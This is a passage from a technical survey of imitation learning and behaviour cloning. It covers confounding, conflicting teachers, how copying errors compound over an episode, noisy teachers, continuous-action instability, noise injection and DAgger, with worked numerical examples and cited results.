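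Imitation is still possible when the reward does not depend on the context and the recordings include every context that occurs at deployment. The visible states and actions then determine the reward, so a student that reproduces their frequencies earns what the teacher earned. The context may still affect how states change, and the student uses what it sees of the context to achieve those frequencies. For example, if rain makes the road slippery but the goal is always to stay in the lane, the student can learn to steer so that the car follows the recorded path in wet or dry weather.

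Other positive results depend on other kinds of knowledge. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives an algorithm for cases where teacher and student see different variables over several decisions. The engineer must know the diagram of which variables affect which, and the algorithm uses it to determine whether imitation is possible and to find a policy for each action.

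Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, include noise that neither teacher nor student can see. In their example, airline staff set ticket prices knowing the seasonal demand, but the prices also move with fluctuating costs that the staff have not yet seen. A student that copies the final prices learns the effect of these costs as if it were part of the staff's strategy. The researchers remove this effect by using history old enough that the current noise cannot have influenced it. They assume that the noise is added to the action and fades within a known number of steps. When the teacher is a trained policy, the engineer can often avoid the problem by recording the action the policy chose rather than what a noisy motor did.

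### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to give the student an extra input z that names the teacher or the task, so that it learns π(a | o, z). With z set to teacher L, the robot arm moves left both times, even without memory. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) uses operator labels in this way for a robot that folds T-shirts. The human operators had different styles, and the label steers the robot towards one style. Human data can take a lot of work to label, and only 44% of that project's full dataset had annotations of the subtasks within each episode. Recordings from trained teachers don't need labelling by hand, because the engineer knows which teacher produced each one.

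Someone still has to choose the label z at deployment. The student may also have no examples of some combinations of label and situation, such as teacher R's label in a situation that only teacher L recorded. Knowing a teacher's name does not give the student hidden facts either, so it would not help the student find the best slot-machine arm. Ortega and colleagues warn against conditioning on a desired outcome, such as a high score, because it can cause delusion. High scores in the recordings come partly from easy episodes, so a student told to achieve one may act as if its own episode were easy.

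If labels are missing, the student can try to infer them from its history. This is safe for an arbitrary habit, like the choice of side in the cup task, but it risks self-delusion when the habit depends on a hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues reduce that risk by training a separate model on data from the student's own exploration to infer the fact from how the environment responds. This model then labels the teachers' recordings and guides the student at deployment.

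The method needs access to the environment and a fact that stays fixed throughout each episode. Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be enough, but only with infinitely many episodes of infinite length in which the teacher tries every action in every state infinitely often. Competent teachers rarely try every action. Even identifying which policy produced a recording can be hard. *Implicit Neural Representations of Individual Behavior* (2026) found that a simulated four-legged robot could take similar actions in very different states, so the states alone did not reliably identify the policy.

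Separating the conflicting data, as the algorithm in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* does, avoids the loss from mixed aims but requires one student per teacher. Separation does not help if a single teacher acts on facts that the student cannot see, because the conflict then lies within that teacher's own data. *Behavior Uncloning* (2026) instead starts with a student trained on all the data and edits its parameters until it shows only the chosen behaviours. The edited policy runs as fast as the original, but each sample in the editing data must be labelled with its behaviour.

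A state carries information about which teacher is acting, because that teacher's earlier actions helped produce it. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, treats this as confounding and proposes reweighting the records with a model of the environment. The student should then learn what a randomly chosen teacher would do if something other than its own actions had put it in that state. This is an average of the teachers' policies with fixed weights, Σᵢ αᵢ πᵢ(a | s).

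The method first trains a model of how the environment changes. The pool is suitable for this, since the next state depends on the current state and action, whichever teacher acted. It then gives each record a weight of one divided by the model's probability for the transition that led to it. In Cho's lecture notes, the final formula places this probability inside the logarithm, where it only adds a constant and cannot change the best policy. For the weights to have any effect, they must multiply the log-probability:

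maximise Σₙ log π(a′ₙ | s′ₙ) / p(s′ₙ | sₙ, aₙ),

where the action aₙ in state sₙ led to state s′ₙ, and a′ₙ is the action the teacher took next.

Suppose that in the cup task the student sees the arm's position, the first move slips to the wrong side 10% of the time, and each teacher then keeps to its habit. On the left side, 90% of the records come from teacher L and 10% from teacher R. The correction multiplies the weights of teacher L's records by 1/0.9 and teacher R's by 1/0.1, which makes their total weights equal and raises the probability that the student turns right into the cup from 0.1 to 0.5.

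So the correlation that Cho removes keeps a student on one route when it acts from start to finish. Fixed weights make more sense when something other than the student determines the state, for instance when an operator hands over control halfway through a task. In a deterministic environment, every recorded transition has a probability of 1, so the weights change nothing. In a noisy one, a few rare transitions can dominate the training, and the probabilities are hard to estimate when the states are camera images. Cho presents the idea as a derivation, without an experiment.

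### Whether an expressive model is enough

Many robotics researchers would say that teachers' disagreements need no special treatment if the model is expressive enough to represent all their behaviours. Such a model does solve one problem, which is that a student trained to minimise squared error predicts the average action. If left is −1 and right is +1, that student outputs 0 and steers straight at the cup. A diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections, can produce either −1 or +1. Many such policies also output several actions at once, called a chunk. If one chunk covers both moves, the arm stays on one side, though it could still switch sides between chunks.

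But representing every behaviour does not help the student choose between them. The student in the theorem about mixed aims reproduces both teachers' actions in exactly the right proportions and still loses a third of a point per step. A larger network also cannot recover a fact that its input leaves out. An expressive model is enough when any of the teachers' behaviours would be acceptable, the student can tell which one it has started, and the choice between them does not depend on facts missing from its input.

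Trained networks also do not always represent everything they could in principle. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) found that a basic diffusion policy for city driving could express both left and right turns but was sometimes inconsistent when it had no route to follow. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, trace part of the difficulty to smoothness. A policy that turns noise into actions through a smooth function cannot give much probability to many widely separated actions, because the function also has to produce actions that lie between them. They also found that standard simulated robot benchmarks contain few situations with several valid actions, and that plain regression remains competitive there. Good scores on these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle conflicting teachers.

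Recordings can also hide the variety in a demonstrator's behaviour. When observations are continuous, almost every situation occurs only once, with a single action. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) points out that such data fit a demonstrator that chooses at random just as well as one whose choice changes sharply with tiny differences in what it sees. Diffusion policies trained on these data often learn only one action per observation. Recording several actions for the same observation, which is easy with a trained teacher, captured more of the demonstrator's variety.

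## How small copying errors grow over an episode

Even where the teachers agree, the student copies them imperfectly. A student that gets one action in a thousand wrong will still make mistakes in some episodes of a cooking game with 400 decisions, and a single misplaced onion can affect every decision that follows. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss in performance can grow with the square of the number of decisions in an episode. Later researchers found conditions under which it grows more slowly, and others under which it grows much faster.

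### The quadratic bound

Suppose that a policy can lose at most one point per step. Let ε be the rate at which the student's action differs from that of a deterministic teacher, averaged over the situations the teacher visits. Now imagine the two playing the same game side by side, with the same luck. Until they first disagree, they are in the same situation, so the error rate measured on the teacher's situations also applies to the student. If εₛ is the error rate at step s, the probability that they have parted by step t is at most ε₁ + … + εₜ, which cannot exceed Hε. After that, the student may lose a point at every step. The shortfall in expected return is therefore

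J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ Σₜ (ε₁ + … + εₜ) ≤ H · Hε = H²ε.

One factor of H counts the opportunities for a first error, and the other counts the steps that this error can spoil.

For a cooking student with H = 400 and ε = 0.001 at every step, the probability of a game without any error is 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 0.67, so about 33% of games contain at least one. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give the expected number of steps lost if the student never recovers from its first error:

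Σₜ ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ · (H − t + 1).

Here ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ is the probability that the first error comes at step t, and H − t + 1 is the number of steps left, including that one. The sum is about 70.5 steps. If a student loses only one step per error, the expected loss is Hε, or 0.4 steps. The two students have the same error rate on the recordings, but one loses about 176 times as many steps as the other.

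| Horizon | Episodes with an error | Steps lost without recovery | Steps lost if each error costs one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18% | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 33% | 70.5 | 0.4 |
| 800 | 55% | 249.7 | 0.8 |

If the student cannot recover from its errors, doubling the horizon H nearly quadruples the loss. The growth slows for very long episodes because the student cannot lose more than H steps.

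The bound gives 160 steps for this example, more than twice the 70.5 in the table, because the table spreads the errors evenly over the episode, while the bound also covers errors that all come at the start. *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, a university lecture (Janson, 2024), gives an example. The first decision leads either to a state that gives one point per step or to a dead end that gives none. The student makes the wrong first decision with probability Hε and copies the teacher perfectly in the good state, so its average error rate on the teacher's situations is still ε. With the same numbers, it enters the dead end in 40% of episodes and loses an average of 0.4 × 399 = 159.6 points per episode.

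An intermediate case comes from Kääriäinen, whose result Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A model learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but in use it has to rely on its own previous output. The expected number of mistakes can then reach

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴴ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

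This is the formula for a two-valued sequence in which a mistake persists until a second mistake cancels it. With ε = 0.001 and H = 400, it gives 62.5 mistakes, so occasional lucky recovery helps only a little here.

The quadratic bound is stated for a given error rate. It doesn't establish how many recordings a student needs to reach that rate, or whether cloning would ever produce the harmful pattern of errors. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on Ross and Bagnell's example, cloning has no shortfall after a single recorded episode. They then construct tasks in which quadratic growth is unavoidable. With S states and N recorded episodes, any method has a shortfall of at least order S·H²/N on some task, even if it can query the teacher while it acts. In a state that never came up during training, the student has no information about what the teacher would do or where each action leads,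 so it can only guess.

In these tasks the teacher may follow a different rule at each step of the episode, so the student has to learn H separate rules. Few trained policies work this way. A neural network normally applies the same parameters at every step, which allows a better guarantee.

### What cross-entropy guarantees about whole episodes

Foster and colleagues obtained such a guarantee by analysing complete episodes instead of single decisions. The probability that a policy π produces a particular episode is

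P(s₁) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Only the factors π(aₜ | sₜ) depend on the student, so the negative logarithm of the product is the sum of the student's cross-entropy terms plus a constant. Minimising cross-entropy on single decisions therefore also maximises the likelihood of the recorded episodes as a whole, and standard results on maximum likelihood apply to the episodes.

Suppose the student selects its policy from a finite set Π that includes the teacher's policy. After n recorded episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

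D²(P_student, P_teacher) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of (√p − √q)² over all possible episodes, where p and q are an episode's probabilities under the two policies. It is 0 when the two distributions are equal and 2 when they do not overlap. The horizon does not appear in this formula.

For a deterministic teacher, let ρ be the probability that the student departs from the teacher's choice at least once in an episode. Foster and colleagues prove that ρ is at most 4D². They also prove that ρ is the same whether the student acts and the teacher's choices serve as the comparison, or the other way round, since the two are in the same situation until the first departure. A measurement on the teacher's episodes thus carries over to the student's own episodes without an extra factor of H. If R is the highest possible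 return, an episode with a departure loses at most R, and the others lose nothing, so

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ R · ρ ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded episodes and δ = 0.05, the limit is 1.4% of R. If a task lasts 400 steps and gives up to one point per step, R is 400 and the limit is 5.6 points.

This result is consistent with the cooking student example. A student that errs in 33% of its games has ρ = 0.33, so the inequality allows a shortfall of up to 132 points, and the student without recovery loses 70.5. The theorem also shows that ρ falls in proportion to 1/n whatever the horizon. With a fixed number of recorded episodes, the limit on ρ stays the same as episodes get longer, so if errors are spread evenly over the steps, the error rate per step must fall.

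The older analysis gives a worse result because it multiplies two worst cases that do not occur together. For a student that fits its recordings exactly, the per-step error rate is highest when the student goes wrong throughout a few unusual episodes, such as those in a kitchen that no recording covers. Each error does the most damage when errors are scattered, with one early error in each of many episodes.

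The horizon can still affect the limit through the size of Π. Suppose a task has 1,000 situations and six actions. If the student applies one deterministic rule throughout the episode, log |Π| is 1,000 · ln 6, or about 1,800. If it needs a separate rule for each of 400 steps, log |Π| is 400 times as large. The limit falls below R, and so becomes informative, after about 14,000 episodes in the first case and 5.7 million in the second. With separate rules, the limit grows quadratically with the horizon, as Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound does.

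A stochastic teacher needs a different argument, because even a perfect copy will often act differently from the teacher by chance. Foster and colleagues show that the shortfall is then, up to constant factors, at most

√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ) / n) + R · log n · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The variance σ² measures how much the teacher's random choices affect its return. It is the average squared change in expected return when the teacher draws its action, summed over the steps of the episode. A teacher that chooses at random between two equally good routes has a variance of zero. The variance is at most R².

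The table omits constants and minor logarithmic terms. The last column is for tasks that give at most one point per step, so R = H.

| Teacher | Limit on the shortfall | Episodes needed to keep the shortfall below a fixed number of points |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | R · log \|Π\| / n | proportional to H |
| Stochastic, no single choice changes the expected return by more than a constant | √(H · log \|Π\| / n) + H · log \|Π\| / n | proportional to H |
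| Stochastic, worst case | R · √(log \|Π\| / n) | proportional to H² |

Halving the shortfall takes twice as many episodes with a deterministic teacher and four times as many in the worst case with a stochastic teacher. The limits in the first and last rows do not depend on the horizon when they are expressed as a share of the highest possible return.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates for every set of policies, even if the student can query the teacher. Under their assumptions, interaction therefore has no general advantage over recordings, at least in how error grows with the horizon, contrary to the usual reading of the quadratic bound.

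Training seldom reaches the exact minimum of the loss, but the guarantee still holds in a weaker form. If the cross-entropy summed over an episode exceeds the minimum by x, the limit on the shortfall rises by an amount of order R·x. If training instead counts errors and leaves an avoidable error rate of x per decision, the shortfall can reach R·H·x. Part of this difference arises because the first x is a sum over the episode and the second is an average per decision. An excess cross-entropy of 0.001 per decision adds up to 0.4 over 400 decisions, and the student could then lose a large part of its return without violating the guarantee. When episodes are long, a loss curve that looks flat near its minimum is therefore only weak evidence that the student will perform well.

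### Experiments with longer episodes

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 in two tasks that do not get harder as they go on. In Walker2d, the policy controls the joints of a simulated two-legged figure to make it walk to the right. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies and sees only the screen image. The researchers trained the teachers by reinforcement learning and made them deterministic by recording the mean action in Walker2d and the most probable action in BeamRider. Each student started with new random parameters but had the same network design as its teacher, so it could in principle represent the teacher exactly. The researchers also rescaled the rewards so that the teacher's average return was the same at every horizon.

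In Walker2d, the shortfall for a given number of recorded episodes was about the same at all horizons. In BeamRider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew. The researchers suggest that this is because longer episodes contain more data: n episodes of length H supply n·H decisions, so a student has ten times as many samples at a horizon of 500 as at 50. If the total number of samples were fixed, longer episodes would mean fewer episodes, and the theoretical limit would rise in proportion to H.

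The results were different in two tasks that become more complex as they get longer. In one, a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles on the way to a goal. In the other, a small language model closes a sequence of brackets in the right order, so it must keep track of all the open ones. The shortfall grew slightly with the horizon for the car and clearly for the brackets. A rough measure of each teacher's complexity, based on the size of its network's weights, also rose much more for the brackets than for the car. This fits the theory, in which a more complex teacher requires a larger Π. So "independent of the horizon" is a fair description only when the task at step 500 resembles the task at step 50.

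In another experiment, on Walker2d with 500 episodes of 500 steps, the cross-entropy on unseen recordings predicted the student's reward well during training. When the researchers trained with squared error instead, validation error was a less reliable guide, because some versions of the student had nearly the same error but earned quite different rewards. The final students still performed about equally well with either loss.

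### Applying the guarantee to pooled data

These theorems and experiments concern one teacher in one environment. The applications to pools below are inferences from the theorems, and Foster and colleagues did not test them.

A pool of deterministic teachers acts as a stochastic teacher wherever they disagree, so the slower rate applies. The slowdown depends on how much the disagreement affects the return. Suppose one teacher always earns 120 points, the other always earns 80, and each supplies half of the episodes. The variance σ² is then at most 400, the variance of the pool's return. If both always earn 100, σ² is zero and the fast rate applies, even though the teachers take different routes. If the student can tell from the observation which teacher's task it is, as with cooks in separate walled areas, the pool is itself deterministic.

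In that last case, each teacher's share αᵢ of the episodes matters, as with coverage. The squared Hellinger distance on teacher i's task can be as large as D²/αᵢ, so the limit for a teacher with 10% of the episodes is ten times the pool's.

The guarantee also requires that some policy in Π reproduces the pool's episodes, and a student without memory may have no such policy. This is true of the cup-task student that sees neither the arm's position nor its own past moves. The squared Hellinger distance between its episodes and the pool's is 0.59 with two moves and 1.91 with ten, close to the maximum of 2. More recordings will not reduce these distances. Giving the student its history can solve the problem, but it makes Π larger, because Π must then include policies that depend on history.

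A student that sees the full state and the step number may also fail to reproduce the pool's episodes, because it can switch between the teachers' routes. But with unlimited data it still matches the teachers' average return, as the previous section showed, so a student can do well without meeting the theorem's condition.

Finally, the student has to act in the environment where its teachers made the recordings. The proof assumes that the student and teacher face the same situations until they first disagree, and a new partner or kitchen changes those situations. Suppose that at every step the new partner makes each next situation at most 1.01 times as likely as it was during recording. A 400-step episode can then be up to 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54, times as likely, and the limit on ρ rises by the same factor. If the partner causes something that never happened in the recordings, there is no limit.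 For Sheng and Paleja's student, the guarantee would cover games with the frozen partners but not with people.

### Teachers that make random slips

The guarantee above compares the student with the teacher that made the recordings, including any mistakes that teacher makes. An engineer may want the student to match a better policy, such as what the teacher would do if it never slipped. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied this goal in June 2026. In their model, the available teacher follows a clean policy π* most of the time but draws its action from a noise distribution ν with probability η:

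π_noisy(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s).

Cloning still reproduces the noisy teacher without difficulty. To recover the clean policy from recordings, the student can search for the policy whose noisy version best explains the data. For a deterministic clean policy and known noise, Sriraman and colleagues prove that its squared Hellinger distance from the clean policy is at most of order

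(1 − η)⁻⁽ᴴ⁺²⁾ · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of recorded episodes needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the horizon. A proof also shows that no offline method can avoid this growth in the worst case.

A teacher's slip affects more than one record, because the wrong action also determines the teacher's next situation. In the worst case, everything recorded after the slip is useless for learning the clean path. If the teacher slips at a rate of η per step, only a fraction (1 − η)ᴴ of episodes with H steps are free of slips. With 400 steps, a slip rate of 0.1% leaves 67% of episodes clean, 1% leaves 1.8%, and 5% leaves about one in 800 million. The problem becomes serious once the slip rate is well above 1/H. It is much milder in tasks where the teacher soon gets back on course, because the later records are useful again.

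Greedy play cannot fully compensate for this, because it corrects scattered errors, as in the chess experiments, only in situations that appear often enough in the recordings. Here the recordings may contain hardly any situations from late in the clean path.

Querying the noisy teacher works better because, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, the student's own action decides what happens next. A wrong label is then one bad training example and leaves the rest of the episode intact. The researchers' algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In each round it plays an episode with the weighted mixture of the candidates, asks the noisy teacher for an action in every situation it reached, and raises the weights of the candidates that best predicted those answers. To bring the squared Hellinger distance from the clean policy down to x, it needs a number of episodes of order

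H² · log |Π| / (x² · (1 − η)²),

which is polynomial in the horizon. NAIL needs to know the noise rate and distribution. A variant works without this knowledge if the clean policy is deterministic, the noise rate is not too high and the noise does not favour any one action too strongly. In that case the number of episodes no longer depends on the horizon.

In the first experiment, a small language model had to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each. The clean teacher was almost always right. The noisy one replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time, and after its first wrong total it wrote only random digits. About 0.3% of its recorded solutions were correct throughout. A student cloned from 3 million of these solutions failed to learn the task, while students trained with two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy.

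One version trains the student to predict an action that the teacher suggests. The other has the student propose an action, then compares the probabilities that the student and teacher assign to it. In both versions, the student generates its training solutions greedily. Standard on-policy distillation, in which the student samples them at random, failed with the noisy teacher in both forms.

It is unclear how much of this failure would occur elsewhere, because the researchers chose the noise as a worst case. Even in the condition without noise, the teacher answers at random whenever the student's solution contains a wrong total, so a student that samples loses its teacher's help after one unlucky draw. This explains why one form of standard distillation stayed near chance even with the teacher without noise, while cloning learned faster than every other method.

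The experiments also varied the length of the sum and the amount of noise. Cloning got worse when solutions were long and noise was frequent, as the theory predicts. In some intermediate conditions, however, the student learned faster or better from slightly noisy data than from clean data, probably because slips exposed it to some situations that a perfect teacher would never reach.

The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version that started at 9.09% correct. The researchers sampled from the teacher at temperature 1, where it solved 59.89% of the test problems, and at temperature 4, where it solved none and its text often degenerated into random characters. All methods used the same 400,000 training problems from another dataset.

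With the teacher at temperature 1, every method that queried it did much better than cloning, and the best reached roughly 40%. At temperature 4, both cloning and standard on-policy distillation fell to 0%. In their main text, Sriraman and colleagues describe only one version of NAIL as effective at this temperature, the one that scores the student's own proposals, but in their appendix they say both versions rose above the student's original accuracy.

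This experiment goes beyond the theory in two ways. The student is smaller than the teacher and may be unable to copy it exactly, which could by itself explain why cloning did worse at temperature 1. Raising the temperature also changes all of the teacher's probabilities instead of adding a fixed share of noise. An engineer with access to the teacher could avoid this problem by recording at a lower temperature, so the result is more relevant to teachers whose mistakes can't be fixed so easily.

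The share of error-free episodes in a pool depends on whether errors are confined to one teacher's episodes or spread across every teacher's steps. If a poor teacher supplies 20% of the episodes and a good one the rest, 80% are free of the poor teacher's errors, however long the episodes are. If every teacher instead makes errors in 20% of its steps, almost no long episode is error-free. Adding more such teachers increases the number of error-free episodes but not their share.

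### Continuous actions

All of these guarantees depend on the student being able to choose exactly the same action as the teacher. This is realistic with six buttons, but a steering angle can take any value in a range. If the teacher steers at 0.300 and the student at 0.301, that counts as a disagreement, and the same will happen at almost every step. The error rate ε is then 1, and so is the probability ρ of a departure during the episode. The quadratic bound becomes H², and Foster and colleagues' inequality limits the shortfall to R, which is the most the student could lose anyway. Measures such as the Hellinger distance have the same defect, because two deterministic policies that output different numbers are as far apart as possible, however close the numbers are.

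Measuring the distance between the student's and teacher's actions is more natural, but then the physics of the system matters. In an unstable system, a small deviation grows from step to step. If it grows by 5% per step, one millimetre becomes 13 centimetres after 100 steps and 17 metres after 200.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such growth can occur even in systems where the effect of any disturbance dies out exponentially, with or without the teacher. The teacher is deterministic, and its action changes smoothly with the state. In some such tasks, a smooth, deterministic student's error when it acts is exponentially larger, as a function of H, than the error achievable on the teacher's data. The result applies to every offline training method that produces such a student. Adding noise to the student's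 actions does not help if the noise is the same in every state.

The proof uses two systems, each with a teacher that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recordings do not contain enough information to tell which system they come from. A student that imitates them closely therefore destabilises at least one of the systems, and its small errors compound there. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate either teacher. The argument depends on the student not knowing how the system responds to its actions.

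Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the teacher's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case, whatever kind of policy it produces.

These are worst cases, and not every task with continuous actions resembles them. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon. They measured return, which can stay high even when the walker's exact movements drift away from the teacher's. A small deviation may matter more in other tasks, such as inserting a part into a narrow hole.

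The theorem for stable systems does not cover students that are not smooth, that remember the past or whose randomness depends on the state. In a simulation of one of the paper's difficult systems, a student trained with squared error drifted further and further from the teacher's path. A diffusion policy drifted less, and executing actions in chunks of four or eight reduced the drift further. Over the whole episode, all of these students did worse than a controller that took no action. That controller made larger errors at first, but they did not accumulate because the system was stable.

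This reason for using diffusion policies and chunks does not depend on conflicting teachers, since here there was only one teacher with one way of acting. During a chunk, the student does not react to its own small deviations, so it cannot amplify them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. Many robot arms come close to meeting this condition when the policy only sets a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there.

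For systems that are unstable without feedback, the recordings have to change. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to the teacher's actions during some of the recordings, which pushes the teacher slightly off its usual path and shows the student how it corrects itself. They prove that this prevents copying errors from growing exponentially, without repeated queries to the teacher, provided that the system is stable under the teacher's control. In simulation, adding noise substantially improved performance on a two-legged runner and worked reliably on a humanoid.

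The teacher can recover from the small disturbances that the noise causes, so the records after a disturbance are the valuable ones. The slips in Sriraman and colleagues' model play a different role. They corrupted the actions from which the student had to infer a clean policy, and in the worst case a slip made the rest of the episode useless.

Simchowitz and colleagues give a related condition under which plain cloning works. Errors compound only to a limited extent if the teacher's recorded paths are spread out enough and the teacher keeps the system stable. A pool might supply some of this spread if its teachers follow slightly different paths but correct deviations in the same way. However, the theorem covers only a single teacher, and teachers that correct deviations differently would bring back the conflicts described in the previous section.

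## How teachers can label situations outside their own demonstrations

An engineer can query a trained teacher in any situation, so the training data can include recoveries from mistakes, as long as the engineer has a way to produce the situations that follow a mistake. The engineer can disturb the teacher while it plays, generate situations close to the recorded ones, or let the student play and label the situations it reaches with the actions the teacher would take. With several teachers, the engineer also needs a rule for choosing which one to query.

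### Disturbing the teacher during recording

Suppose a car has to follow the centre line of a road. Let x be its distance from the line and u the steering correction, so that its next distance is 1.05x + u. The teacher steers by u = −0.55x, which halves the distance at every step. A teacher that starts on the line stays there, so every record has x = 0 and u = 0. A student that never steers fits these records perfectly, but any small deviation from the line grows by 5% per step.

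Now the engineer adds random pushes to the teacher's steering. A push of 10 cm produces a record with x = 10 and u = −5.5. The student that never steers does not fit this record. The record should contain the correction the teacher chose, without the random push, so that the student does not learn to copy the noise.

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that such noise can stop copying errors from growing exponentially, and they also explained why it can be so simple. The noise has a fixed strength, is equally strong in every direction of the action, and does not depend on the student. It enters the system through the actions, as the student's errors do, so it pushes the teacher in the directions where the student needs to see corrections.

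The proof assumes that the teacher steers the system back after a disturbance. For any two runs under the teacher's control, with states s and s′ and pushes u and u′, the distance between them must satisfy

‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ ≤ C · ρᵗ⁻¹ · ‖s₁ − s′₁‖ + C · Σₖ ρᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖,

where the sum runs over the steps before t and ρ is below 1. The effect of each push therefore dies out exponentially. The car satisfies this with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

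Action chunking would not help here, because the car is unstable without feedback. Over a 50-step chunk, a deviation would grow more than elevenfold before the student received a new observation.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of a two-legged runner, strong enough noise worked about as well as more elaborate methods that query the teacher repeatedly. On a humanoid, some of those methods did worse, partly because the early students performed so badly that they reached unhelpful situations.

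Noise has a similar use in the kitchen. If the teacher takes a random action in 1% of its steps, it will sometimes drop an onion in the wrong place and then show how to clear it away. But random slips may differ from a particular student's mistakes, especially if that student keeps making the same one.

### Asking about invented situations

An earlier method, from 2022, needs no further play at all. In augmented policy cloning, Galashov and colleagues take each recorded state s, add M small random changes δ, and ask the teacher for an action a′ in each changed state. The student then minimises

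L = −log π(a | s) − (1/M) · Σⱼ log π(a′ⱼ | s + δⱼ).

The researchers compared this with a simpler method from image recognition, which changes the input but keeps the old label. This suits images because a slightly blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. But a car 10 cm from the centre line needs a different action from a car on the line, so the simpler method would label x = 10 with u = 0 and teach the student not to steer back.

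On simulated humanoids, querying the teacher worked much better than plain cloning when there were few recordings. It also reduced the performance lost when the student's network was smaller than the teacher's. In a peg-insertion task where the student saw camera images instead of the target's exact position, querying the teacher was the only one of the three methods that learned.

The invented states stay close to the recorded ones, so they cover small deviations but not the long-term consequences of a mistake. Some can also be impossible, such as one where a cook stands inside a counter, and the teacher's label for such a state is useless.

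### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, lets the student's own play produce the situations. Ross and colleagues introduced it with experiments in which a student learned to steer in a racing game from a person and to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a first student on the teacher's recordings.
2. Let the current student act. In early rounds, the teacher may take some of the actions.
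3. In every situation this play reaches, record the action the teacher would choose, whether or not anyone took it.
4. Add these records to all the earlier ones and train the student again on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2.

If the student puts an onion where the clean dishes belong, the next training set includes that situation, labelled with the action the teacher would take. The retrained student then makes different mistakes, and the teacher labels those situations in the next round. Over many rounds, the teacher's average share of the actions must fall to zero, so that the situations come from the student's actions alone.

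DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of making a series of choices while new data arrive. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. In DAgger, each round measures the loss on the situations that the current student reached. If some policy can copy the teacher in all the collected situations, a no-regret algorithm drives the students' average error on their own situations towards zero, so at least one student has a low error in the situations it reaches. According to *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), retraining on the whole set is only one way to get this guarantee. Gradient descent on each new batch also provides it, and suits large networks.

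How much a remaining error costs depends on whether the teacher could repair it. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if someone takes action a in situation s and the teacher plays from then on. The recoverability parameter μ is the most that one wrong action can lose:

μ = max over s, a and steps of [Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, a)],

with negative values counted as zero. The student's shortfall is a sum of such losses along its own path:

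J(teacher) − J(student) = Σₜ E[Q(sₜ, teacher's action) − Q(sₜ, student's action)].

With a deterministic teacher, a term is zero when the two actions agree and at most μ when they differ. A student that errs in a fraction ε of the situations it visits therefore loses at most μHε. After n labelled episodes, ε can be as low as order log|Π|/n, where |Π| is again the number of candidate policies, and this gives the bound that Foster and colleagues state for DAgger:

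J(teacher) − J(student) ≲ μ · H · log|Π| / n.

The cooking student again has H = 400 and an error rate of 0.001, but the error rate is now measured on the situations the student itself reaches, and the student loses one point for each lost step. If the teacher could fix any mistake within ten steps, μ is 10 and the student loses at most 4 points. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the game, μ can be as high as 400 and the limit rises to 160 points, the same as the quadratic bound for cloning. Labels help little in that case because the teacher cannot show the student how to recover.

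If the student applies the same rule at every step, this bound only matches the one for cloning with cross-entropy, even when μ is 1. Foster and colleagues suspect that the benefits engineers see in practice come from factors the theory leaves out, such as targets that are easier for the network to represent.

### Routing between several teachers

With several teachers, step 3 needs a routing rule k(s) to choose which teacher labels each situation s. The student then minimises its average disagreement with π_k(s) over the situations it reaches. In a kitchen with three cooks, the obvious rule is that teacher 2 labels every situation the student meets while playing as cook 2.

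Routing also resolves conflicts between teachers differently, because only one teacher labels each situation, even if that teacher would rarely have reached it itself. But this holds only if the student's input includes whatever the routing rule depends on. If the rule uses a task label that the student does not receive, the student again learns a mixture of the teachers' actions.

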